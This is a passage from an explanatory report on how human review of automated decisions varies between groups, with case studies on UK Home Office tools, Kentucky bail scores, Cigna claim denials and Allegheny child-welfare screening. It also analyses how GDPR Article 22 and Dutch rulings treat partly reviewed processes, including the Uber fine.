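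The tool originally used eight risk factors. Maxwell's *The Home Office Laboratory* lists the three that are public as the couple's interactions before the registrar, their shared travel and the difference in their ages. The legal charity Public Law Project spent years trying to obtain the rest through freedom of information requests. According to Legal Action Group, the charity learned that the tool is a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, and that the Home Office had continuing concerns about bias in the historical data used to train it. By early 2023 the tool used six factors, but the Home Office did not explain when or why it had changed them.

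The human review has changed too. An early Home Office equality assessment suggested that some red cases went to investigation without human review. Officials have had to review every red case since at least the end of 2021. Before that, the tool may have determined both outcomes for some couples, so whether a criticism or defence of the process is right can depend on the year it describes.

The Bureau found figures by nationality in the equality assessment. Couples involving people from Bulgaria, Greece, Romania and Albania had the highest rates of red ratings, between 20% and 25%. openDemocracy later reported a Public Law Project finding about investigations, the step after the rating. Marriages involving Albanians were almost twice as likely to be investigated as those involving Bangladeshis, the next-highest nationality. If both sets of figures are right, Greeks and Bulgarians were near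 the top for red ratings but below Bangladeshis for investigations. Officials may have cleared many of the red-rated Greek and Bulgarian couples, which would be a sign of real review, or the tool may have changed between the two dates. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A high red rate might also reflect a high rate of sham marriages. EIN's *Marriages involving Greeks, Bulgarians, Romanians and Albanians are disproportionately investigated, PLP says* quotes the charity's reply that the only evidence for this is the tool's own output. Other evidence is hard to collect when officials investigate only red-rated couples, because they never find out how many green-rated marriages are shams. A model that learns from those investigations will have the most data on the nationalities it already flags most often. An investigation also doesn't mean that the suspicion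 was sound. In a 2016 pilot of an earlier Home Office process, a high proportion of the couples turned out to be genuine, according to the *Sham Marriage report*.

In 2023 an information tribunal accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination" in the system, as Public Law Project reported when it began a legal challenge. More recent official material contains little about the tool. Home Office (2025) guidance for staff covers the separate roles of the unit that handles referrals and the officers who investigate, and Parallel Parliament's *Sham Marriage* records a new national structure to coordinate enforcement. Neither shows a change in how the tool rates couples.

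### The case for automating only favourable outcomes

Governments have a good argument for having officers review only the cases that might end in refusal. A wrongful refusal can separate a family, while a wrongful approval does the applicant no harm. Applicants with simple cases also get an answer sooner. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* gives both reasons, citing faster decisions for clients and more time for officers to spend on complex files.

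People who miss the fast track wait longer than those who get it, but they may still wait less than they would have without the software, depending on what managers do with the staff time it saves. An office with 1,000 files and enough officers to decide 100 a week needs ten weeks to finish. If software settles 400 files, the officers can finish the other 600 in six weeks, provided those files take no longer than average. If the office uses the savings to halve its staff, the same 600 files take twelve weeks.

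Automatic approval also spares people the risk of a reviewer's mistake. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a visa, and 900 in each group qualify. Officers wrongly refuse 5% of the qualified applicants they see, so without software they wrongly refuse 45 people in each group. Now suppose software correctly approves 600 qualified people in group A but only 200 in group B, whose members have travelled less. Officers then wrongly refuse 15 of the remaining 300 qualified people in group A and 35 of the remaining 700 in group B.

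Both groups are better off than before, which is the best defence of the design. But qualified people in group B are now more than twice as likely as those in group A to be wrongly refused, although the software made no errors and the officers treated everyone alike.

Group B's gain is also fragile because it depends on officers judging each file as they did before. An officer who sees that eligibility is still undecided on a visa file can infer that the software did not approve it. In the example, unqualified applicants account for 10% of all files but almost 17% of those that reach officers. Officers who notice this change may look harder for reasons to refuse. If that raises their rate of wrongful refusals from 5% to 6.5%, group B receives about 46 wrongful refusals, slightly more than without the software. At 8%, it receives 56.

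The Home Office's reviewers have an even plainer cue, since every couple they see has a red rating. An office could measure the cue's effect by mixing in some unmarked files that the software would have approved, and comparing how often reviewers refuse similar applicants with and without the cue.

The argument for automatic approval is weaker when people compete for a fixed number of places. Hiring one applicant leaves fewer jobs for the others, whereas granting one visitor a visa does not usually prevent another from getting one. If a company has 1,000 applicants for 30 posts and lets software fill 25 of them with the candidates it ranks highest, every automatic decision is favourable to the person who receives it. The other 975 applicants get a careful human reading, but only five posts are left for them.

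## When reviewers check some groups' cases less closely

In the benefits office from the opening example, reviewers signed off on all 10,000 claims but never changed a recommendation about group B. No threshold or filter kept group B's 2,000 files from them. If the reviewers signed those files without reading them, the decisions about group B were in effect automated. The office's procedures, staffing and automation rate would look the same as if the reviewers had read every page.

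### Why attention differs between groups

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, is the best-known reason why review becomes a formality. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error it causes: a reviewer may miss a problem because the software did not flag it, or may act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore the software's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the advice is good.

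Automation bias leads to selective automation only if reviewers rely on the software more for some people than for others. If they trust it equally in every case, everyone gets a machine decision.

Prejudice can lead reviewers to check some groups' cases less closely through selective adherence, which means they follow a system's advice more readily when it fits what they already believe about a group. A reviewer who expects people of a certain nationality to cheat may immediately accept a fraud warning about one of them, but look for an innocent explanation when the same warning concerns someone else.

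Managers can produce a similar difference by setting targets. Suppose reviewers work seven hours a day and must finish either 70 "simple" files or 20 "complex" ones. That leaves 6 minutes for a simple file and 21 for a complex one. If the supporting documents for each file take ten minutes to read, reviewers can't meet the target for simple files and read all the documents. A nationality with 80% of its files in the simple stream then gets much less checking than one with 30%. Labeling files "simple" may reduce checking further, because it affects what reviewers expect before they open them.

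Reviewers may also lack the skill to check some cases. Someone who cannot read the language of a claimant's medical letters, or knows nothing about a rare illness, can judge only whether the recommendation looks plausible, so they have no grounds for changing it even though they have the authority to. Earlier studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise found that time pressure and complex tasks can increase overreliance, that accountability to others reduces it, and that reviewers' experience and confidence also affect it.

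### Experiments on trust and stereotypes

In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested separately for automation bias and selective adherence. Each participant saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This comparison would not detect people who trusted both sources too much.

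The second experiment, with 904 participants, again found no automation bias. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. They did so whether the prediction came from software or a person. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. That may be right, but civil servants could also differ from the earlier participants in other ways.

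In another Dutch experiment, police officers did follow advice selectively, although the beliefs involved were about their work and not ethnic groups. *'Just like I thought'* tested a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system on officers, who trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This tendency can protect the public from a bad recommendation when an officer's intuition is good, but an officer with bad intuition may discard a fair one.

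In *Disparate Interactions*, a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen asked participants to predict the risk posed by American defendants and showed some of them an algorithm's prediction. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, participants who saw the algorithm's advice predicted better than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice also made them less likely to wrongly rate defendants as dangerous, whether the defendants were Black or white. But when the risk was high, the advice affected the two groups differently.

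*Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, a study of staff who advise American courts on release before trial, found that staff were more likely to recommend conditions on release for high-risk than for low-risk white defendants, but that risk level made no such difference for Black defendants. A low score therefore seems to have helped Black defendants less than white defendants.

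Income can have a similar effect. Molyneaux (2024), in *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, describes an experiment in which American judges sentenced a hypothetical defendant. They were less likely to imprison a poor defendant than an affluent one when they had no risk score, but more likely to when they had one.

### The Joint Research Centre study

The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system after a warning about it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, report the full study, and a shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gives the main results. The experiment had three steps:

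1. In Italy and Germany, 528 people did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They became the "applicants" for jobs and loans.
2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
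3. The researchers then showed 12 pairs of applicants to each of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, who chose one from each pair. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one.

The researchers told people in the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it just as readily as the other group followed the fair model. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic models, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair models removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

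These professionals often rejected the software's recommendations. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by following the advice every time, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion. Their frequent disagreement with the discriminatory model did not remove its discrimination, though a manager who looked only at their override rate would have thought they were supervising it very actively.

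Professionals who had said they preferred one gender or nationality also tended to choose it, and did so to the same extent with a fair model, a generic model or no model. The models' advice seems to have shifted everyone's choices without making individual prejudices stronger or weaker.

Reviewers in the experiment saw only the six characteristics that the generic model used, and had no file to read or person to call. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, so they had no financial reason to correct discrimination. But real employers may create the same incentive. The 13 participants interviewed afterward generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

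### Kentucky's bail judges

In June 2011 a law in the US state of Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether an arrested person must pay money to leave jail. It also made release without money bail the default for anyone with a low or moderate score. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason.

Court staff calculated the score from a checklist. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and having no verified local address added 2. A total of 5 or less counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and anything higher as high. Staff presented each case to a judge, who had a few minutes to decide.

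Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, analysed 383,080 of these decisions, made about male defendants between July 2009 and June 2013. After the law took effect, judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Differences in risk level did not explain the gap, and differences in charges and criminal histories explained little of its growth.

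For low-risk defendants, most of the growth in the racial gap came from differences between judges. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the new default more than judges in counties with larger Black populations. A statewide racial gap could therefore arise even if every judge treated the defendants in their own court alike. Albright suggests that judges in the larger counties, which also have larger Black populations, may be more experienced and so less responsive to policy suggestions.

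For moderate-risk defendants, the racial gap persisted when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month. This may be because the label is broad. A defendant with 6 points and one with 13 are both "moderate", so the judge has to guess how risky each one is, and race may influence the guess. Criminal Legal News quotes a description of judges treating "moderate" as low risk for white defendants but as a sign of high risk for Black defendants. Albright calls her evidence on this point suggestive, and judges may also have known things about defendants that the court's data did not include.

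In Kentucky, judges overrode the software's advice more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. The advice was lenient, so Black defendants were worse off. More overrides do not necessarily mean better checking. Suppose software recommends release for 1,000 people in each of two groups and is wrong about 100 in each. Judges override 60 recommendations in group A and 150 in group B, and catch 50 errors in each group. The other overrides are mistakes, so 10 people in group A and 100 in group B wrongly lose the chance of release.

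Overall, Kentucky's judges departed from the recommendations about two-thirds of the time, according to a study that Molyneaux cites. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* calculates that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by only 4.

The advice still affected how judges set bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a later study of the same law, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk score. Albright estimates that judges, who could see the scores before 2011, were already using them in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

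Lenient bail also became about 15 percentage points more common for people with a minor charge and no risk factors, although judges learned nothing new about them from the score. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, because some of the blame goes to whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. A reviewer may therefore agree with software they don't greatly trust because agreeing is safer.

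Researchers have found similar differences outside Kentucky. *Man and machine* cites a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice. Shang (2025) reports in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* that New York City judges do not follow or depart from assessment recommendations consistently across races.

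### Visa streams and 1.2-second denials

The Home Office's visa streaming tool gave each applicant a risk level, which came with an instruction about how closely to check the file. Only officers with high-risk files had a warning and a reason to keep searching for problems. Two people with equally strong applications and the same small paperwork mistake could therefore get different results, because only one officer was looking for mistakes.

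A higher refusal rate among high-risk applicants would not prove that this happened, because their applications may have been weaker. A better test would give officers the same files with and without the risk level.

According to a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to find claims in which the treatment did not match its list of acceptable treatments for the diagnosis. Company doctors then reportedly signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

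At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. The speed is an average, so doctors may have reviewed some cases carefully, but not many. Reading just 1,000 of the files for five minutes each would have taken 83 of those hours. The patients who got machine decisions were those whose diagnosis and treatment did not match the list, for whatever reason.

Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said PxDx speeds up payments to doctors and does not deny anyone care, because the reviews take place after treatment. Patients sued in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without establishing how the doctors had worked.

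### When reviewers caught the errors

Call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that rated the risk in each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in", and a worker could decide against an investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

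The county later found that a technical fault had given the software some wrong inputs, so workers had seen the wrong score in some cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers saw and the decisions they made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

Workers did respond to the software. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. But they sent only 66% of the cases that displayed the label, and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They were better still at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the underrated cases they sent led to services for the family, compared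 with 15% of the others, which supports their choices.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared groups. After the launch, investigation rates for cases that deserved the mandatory label rose for both Black and white children, and slightly more for white children. They found no apparent link between the investigation rate for these cases and poverty in the family's neighbourhood. This is good evidence that human review can work in a busy public office without neglecting some groups.

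The evidence is weaker for errors that overstated the risk. Workers still investigated 57% of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label, and outside the highest scores they corrected inflated scores much less clearly than scores that were too low. A call worker may fear missing an abused child more than troubling a family unnecessarily. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found the opposite pattern among Maryland judges, who tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly high but were more likely to accept ones that were too low for violent offences.

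The call workers differed from the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment in several ways. They had heard the call themselves, and they had the access and time to look up the family's records in a separate data system, which still held the correct information when the software's inputs were wrong. They had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived, so they knew how to interpret the records without a score. They could also override the software, although in the highest-risk cases they had to persuade a supervisor.

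The study cannot show which of these mattered most, because the call workers had all of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who start work when the software is already in use would do as well.

Independent information seems to matter for judges too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked. A reviewer's power to override therefore does little to help a person if the reviewer sees only the software's summary of the file.

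### What seems to restore checking

Changing the display has had disappointing results. Explanations did not change the Dutch police officers' trust in the recommendations. In the American pretrial study, new ways of presenting the risk assessment did not make staff use it more. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of helping people judge answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right, and concluded that giving them meaningful help is far from simple.

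Advice can also make reviewers more accurate overall but less accurate when the software is wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied checks on debt claims in which the debtor had not answered the lawsuit. AI assistance improved accuracy on most of the checks, by up to about ten percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its recommendation tended to do slightly worse than people who worked alone. Average accuracy varied by less than two percentage points with the debtor's race or gender. If a tool made most of its errors on one group's cases, however, the same pattern could leave that group worse off while helping everyone else.

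Rules about paperwork can discourage checking. Kentucky's judges had to explain departing from the default but not following it, which made agreeing easier as well as safer. An office could ask reviewers to explain a sample of their agreements too, and to name the document in the file that supports each one. That would make careless agreement harder, although a hurried reviewer could still copy the software's reasons.

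Gaudeul and colleagues propose giving reviewers clearer guidance on when to override, a way to justify their overrides, and regular feedback on their performance and biases. The professionals they interviewed wanted such guidance and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. The study did not test these proposals.

Workload may be the most important thing to change, and it is among the least studied. None of these experiments gave reviewers more time for one group's files than for another's, or compared reviewers who could read a claimant's documents with those who could not. An office could test the effect of time by randomly doubling the time allowed for some files in its fastest stream, then comparing how many mistakes reviewers find. If reviewers find no more mistakes with the extra time, either it was not enough or the recommendations were already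 right. The office could find out which by thoroughly rereading a few files.

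## How European and British data protection law treats partly reviewed processes

If reviewers in the benefits office never really examined group B's files, Article 22 of the GDPR protects those 2,000 claimants only if courts judge each person's decision separately. If courts judge the process as a whole, the article covers none of the office's decisions, because reviewers did examine group A's claims. The leading rulings do not explicitly choose between these approaches, but most fit the first better.

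Group B has some protection whether or not Article 22 applies, because the rest of the GDPR still covers automated decisions, as Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022) point out in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*. The Dutch regulator, for example, found a system for detecting benefit fraud unfair because it took account of people's dual nationality. On the process reading, however, group B loses Article 22's restriction on whether the decision can be automated, and the specific rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

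### The case for each reading

Article 22's safeguards also use the singular wording that favours the individual reading. If an organisation automates a decision because of a contract or with someone's consent, that person can ask for human intervention and contest "the decision". A claimant in group B can contest only the decision about her own claim, and a reviewer's careful work on a neighbour's file does not count as human intervention in her case.

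The best argument for the process reading is that organisations need to know in advance whether their decisions are solely automated. They need to know because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, regards Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anybody objects, and because they must tell people about such decisions when they collect their data. They cannot know in advance if the answer depends on how closely a reviewer paid attention to a particular case. Taken literally, the individual reading would prohibit any decision that a reviewer approved carelessly.

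A more workable version would group cases that an organisation can predict it will treat the same way. An office knows in advance that no one reviews claims above its confidence threshold, or that its fastest stream leaves reviewers too little time to read the documents. It can assess each of those routes separately and disregard occasional lapses. This is harder when reviewers trust the software more for some nationalities than for others, because all the files follow the same route and the difference shows up only in statistics that the office may never have compiled.

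The purpose of Article 22 also favours reading it as applying to each decision individually. The GDPR's preamble connects the safeguards with errors and discriminatory effects, and both can fall on a small group. If good review of most cases exempted the whole process, an office could properly review 8,000 easy claims, automate 2,000 difficult ones and owe those 2,000 people none of the safeguards.

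The authorities' main guidelines, WP251, can be read to support either side. In Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna's summary, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in the decision-making process. "Process" could mean the office's whole operation, or only the steps that lead to one person's decision. Like the Spanish guidance, WP251 does not count routine sign-offs as meaningful involvement.

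WP251 gives the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and uses software to sift out unsuitable ones and produce a shortlist. The guidelines treat the sift as automated decision-making that the employer may be able to justify as necessary for entering into a contract. This suggests that later interviews with the shortlisted candidates do not take the whole process outside Article 22. If they did, the employer would not need a justification.

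Guidelines do not bind courts. Veale and Edwards (2017), in *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions in the Article 29 Working Party Draft*, thought the draft of WP251 sometimes seemed to make or extend rules instead of interpreting them. National courts have also been less demanding than the guidelines. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna reviewed more than 70 court rulings, regulatory decisions and other official documents issued up to April 2022. They found that in a number of disputes, courts had not applied Article 22 because there was some human involvement, often limited.

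### Which step is the decision, and which effects count

Even on the individual reading, a court must identify which step in a person's case counts as the decision. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe a decision as a resolution about a person that is formal enough to distinguish from steps that "prepare, support, complement or head off decision-making". If only the final letter meets that description, a human reviewer at the end of the process is enough to keep the decision from being solely automated, whatever the software did earlier. But an applicant rejected by a recruitment filter never reaches that reviewer, so the filter's rejection is the only step that could count as a decision in that applicant's case.

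Courts also have to settle whether Article 22 covers only decisions that actually affected someone, or also those that could have. Suppose a ride-hailing company's software checks 10,000 drivers for signs of fraud and automatically suspends 50. Article 22 applies only to those 50 if the effect must be actual, but to all 10,000 if a potential effect is enough, because the software could have suspended any of them. The drivers who weren't suspended could then also ask the company to explain how the check works.

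The wording gives some support to the narrower view, since it refers to a decision that "produces" legal effects or "significantly affects" someone. But a prohibition has to apply before the decision is made, when nobody yet knows which drivers the software will suspend, so a company that waited for the results could not comply in time.

### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases in which drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola wanted to know how the companies' algorithms had used their data. Under the GDPR, people subject to Article 22 decisions can obtain meaningful information about the logic behind them, so the court had to determine whether the companies had made such decisions. It granted most of the requests, according to Metikoš's commentary on the rulings, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023).

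In one of the Uber cases, the company had accused drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts. The drivers lost significant income and had no personal contact with Uber about it, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that the reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court also refused to let Uber withhold an explanation of the decisions as a trade secret. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

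According to WageIndicator, the Ola case concerned a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. These steps come well before any driver loses an account, but the court considered their possible effects on drivers. They could affect how much work drivers got or lead to accusations that might make them lose a taxi licence, and the financial effects could recur with each new decision.

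The drivers in these cases asked about their own data, and the court considered how the companies had treated those drivers. Human work elsewhere in the business did not help Uber's case. But the court was not considering a process in which staff reviewed some drivers' cases properly and others only symbolically, so it did not have to decide whether the proper reviews could make up for the symbolic ones.

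### SCHUFA and the lender's habits

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. If the court had agreed, the applicant could have been left without legal protection, because the bank could have said its staff made the decision and SCHUFA could have denied making one.

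The court closed that gap by holding that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the case before it, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The ruling therefore treats an earlier automated step as the decision when the human step after it makes little difference.

However, a court has to look at other people's cases to find out whether a lender draws strongly on a score, and the answer depends on which cases it counts. Suppose 10,000 people with poor scores apply to a bank, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. Staff lend to 30% of group A despite their scores, but to only 1% of group B.

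| | Poor scores | Refused | Share of scores followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 6,300 | 70% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |
| All applicants | 10,000 | 7,290 | 72.9% |

A court looking at the bottom row might well conclude that the bank's staff make up their own minds, although they almost never do for group B. The judgment contains no rule for choosing between the two rows, because nobody in the case suggested that the bank treated groups differently. An applicant from group B would have a good argument for using the middle row, if she could get the figures.

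Authorities have since applied Article 22 to other early steps in a process. Austria's regulator ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

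### The Dutch regulator on tax returns

The most detailed official analysis of a partly reviewed process comes from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The government asked it about software that selects tax returns and benefit claims for checking, and it replied in October 2024 with the opinion *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*. The authority relied on the tax office's description of its system and did not conduct its own investigation.

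The tax office runs every return through a set of selection rules. One rule might pick out first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes. Software issues the tax assessment if no rule applies; otherwise the return goes to an official. The regulator considers this selection a decision in itself, because it defines a decision as any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. It also holds that the software profiles everyone it screens, not only the people it picks out, since marking 1% of applications as risky puts the other 99% in a low-risk category.

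The regulator then assessed the possible results separately:

| What happens to the return | How Article 22 applies |
|---|---|
| No rule selects it, and software issues the assessment | The assessment is solely automated, but Dutch law allows it with safeguards |
| An official checks it before the assessment | Article 22 does not normally apply, because a person took a meaningful part |
| The selection has serious consequences apart from the assessment | The selection may itself be a prohibited decision |

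On this version of the individual reading, unchecked returns remain within Article 22 even if officials carefully check thousands of others. Whether a checked return is exempt also depends on what the official knows. An official who does not understand the selection rule cannot test whether its assumption is true of the taxpayer, so the regulator would not count the check as meaningful. If the computer alone in effect decides who gets a home visit, that is also an automated decision.

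The regulator's reason for finding the unchecked returns lawful is less convincing. Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions unless the decisions are based on profiling. The regulator concluded that the assessments pass this test because the profile affects only whether an official looks at the return, while the amount of tax depends on figures from the taxpayer, their employer or their bank. The profile does not affect the calculation, but on this reasoning the stricter rule on profiling does not apply even when a public body uses profiles to decide whose cases nobody will read.

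The regulator also thought that not being selected has no significant effect, because taxpayers get the assessment that their own return implies. But a taxpayer who has forgotten a deduction gets an assessment that is too high, and nobody notices. Elsewhere in the same opinion, the regulator recognises this problem and wants the software to also flag signs that people have made mistakes to their own disadvantage, so that the state does not use automation only to protect itself.

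For people the software selects, the regulator does not regard extra questions, a later assessment or one thorough check as significant effects. It does if selection in one year leads to selection in the next, or if the tax office shares the risk label with other bodies. If selection rules give certain groups a substantially higher chance of corrections and investigations year after year, that effect can also become significant once it is serious enough. The tax office would then have to change its rules or its checking policy.

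The regulator, citing the Ola ruling, asks whether the type of decision could significantly affect people, not whether a particular decision did. It also accepts that Article 22 can cover favourable decisions. The Dutch text uses a word for "affects" that suggests harm, but the English, French and German versions are more neutral.

### The Dutch guidance of July 2025

The same regulator published guidance on human intervention in July 2025, organised around people, technology and design, process, and governance. The announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a review.

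The announcement also says that a decision is not solely automated, and so falls outside Article 22, if there is meaningful human intervention "in the process". An organisation could quote this in support of the process reading, but "process" here probably means the steps leading to one person's decision. The guidance expressly leaves open what counts as a decision, so it does not settle whose decision the intervention has to reach. Nine months earlier, the regulator had separated the checked tax returns from the unchecked ones, and it gave no sign of having changed its mind.

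In an earlier draft, opened for consultation in March 2025, the regulator expected reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when necessary, according to PPC Land. By that standard, a zero override rate for group B is acceptable only if no recommendation about that group needed changing.

### The €825 million Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and for not telling them enough about it. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

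The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch regulator took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for giving drivers poor information and €290 million for sending their data to the United States.

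The regulator objected to how Uber deactivated accounts between 2018 and 2022. Its findings covered two kinds of trigger:

- If Uber's systems suspected fraud, they temporarily suspended the driver. Suspicious behaviour included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them.
- If a driver's customer ratings were too low, the systems suspended the account temporarily, and permanently if the ratings stayed low.

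CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the result to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Blocking a driver's account had a significant effect because the driver could not take rides or earn money through Uber. Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

The fine reflects Uber's size. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the cap was roughly €1.78 billion, and the fine is a little under half of that. The regulator has not published how much of the fine is for the automated decisions and how much is for the lack of information.

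Uber disputes the decision. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers challenge suspensions (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and did not become permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the finding about low ratings. Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

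Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber's position slightly differently, saying that the company "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts by software alone, which would imply that it once did. The article relies on Uber's statement to Reuters, so the difference may only be loose paraphrase. Uber said in a statement to the Associated Press that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (*Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, ABC News, 2026).

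The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

If the decision survives the appeal, it will be hard to defend an automated step by pointing to later human review. Uber said that a person reviewed fraud cases before any deactivation became permanent. The regulator still treated the temporary suspension as a separate decision, because drivers lost income while suspended. It assessed human involvement separately for each type of deactivation, rather than across Uber's handling of drivers as a whole.

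The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, so it does not measure how many people the violations affected. Uber also used it to challenge the amount of the fine. A small number of automated cases would be a better defence if the law applied to the process as a whole than if it applied to each individual case, because a person who gets a machine decision is no better off when few others do.

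The case does not settle what happens when reviewers are present but look less closely at some groups, because the regulator found that no person took part in any of the deactivations it penalised. Suppose a platform sends every low-rated driver's case to a reviewer who can read messages in French but not in Romanian, and who properly reviews the French speakers' cases but only signs off on the Romanian speakers' cases. A regulator could call the Romanian speakers' reviews symbolic, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber's, but it would first have to separate their cases from the rest, and the Uber decision does not specify when to do that.

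### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The safeguards in the new Articles 22A to 22D have been in force since 5 February 2026:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.
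- Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on significant automated decisions that use special-category data.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for other significant automated decisions. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets the government make regulations about these rules, including about when human involvement counts as meaningful.

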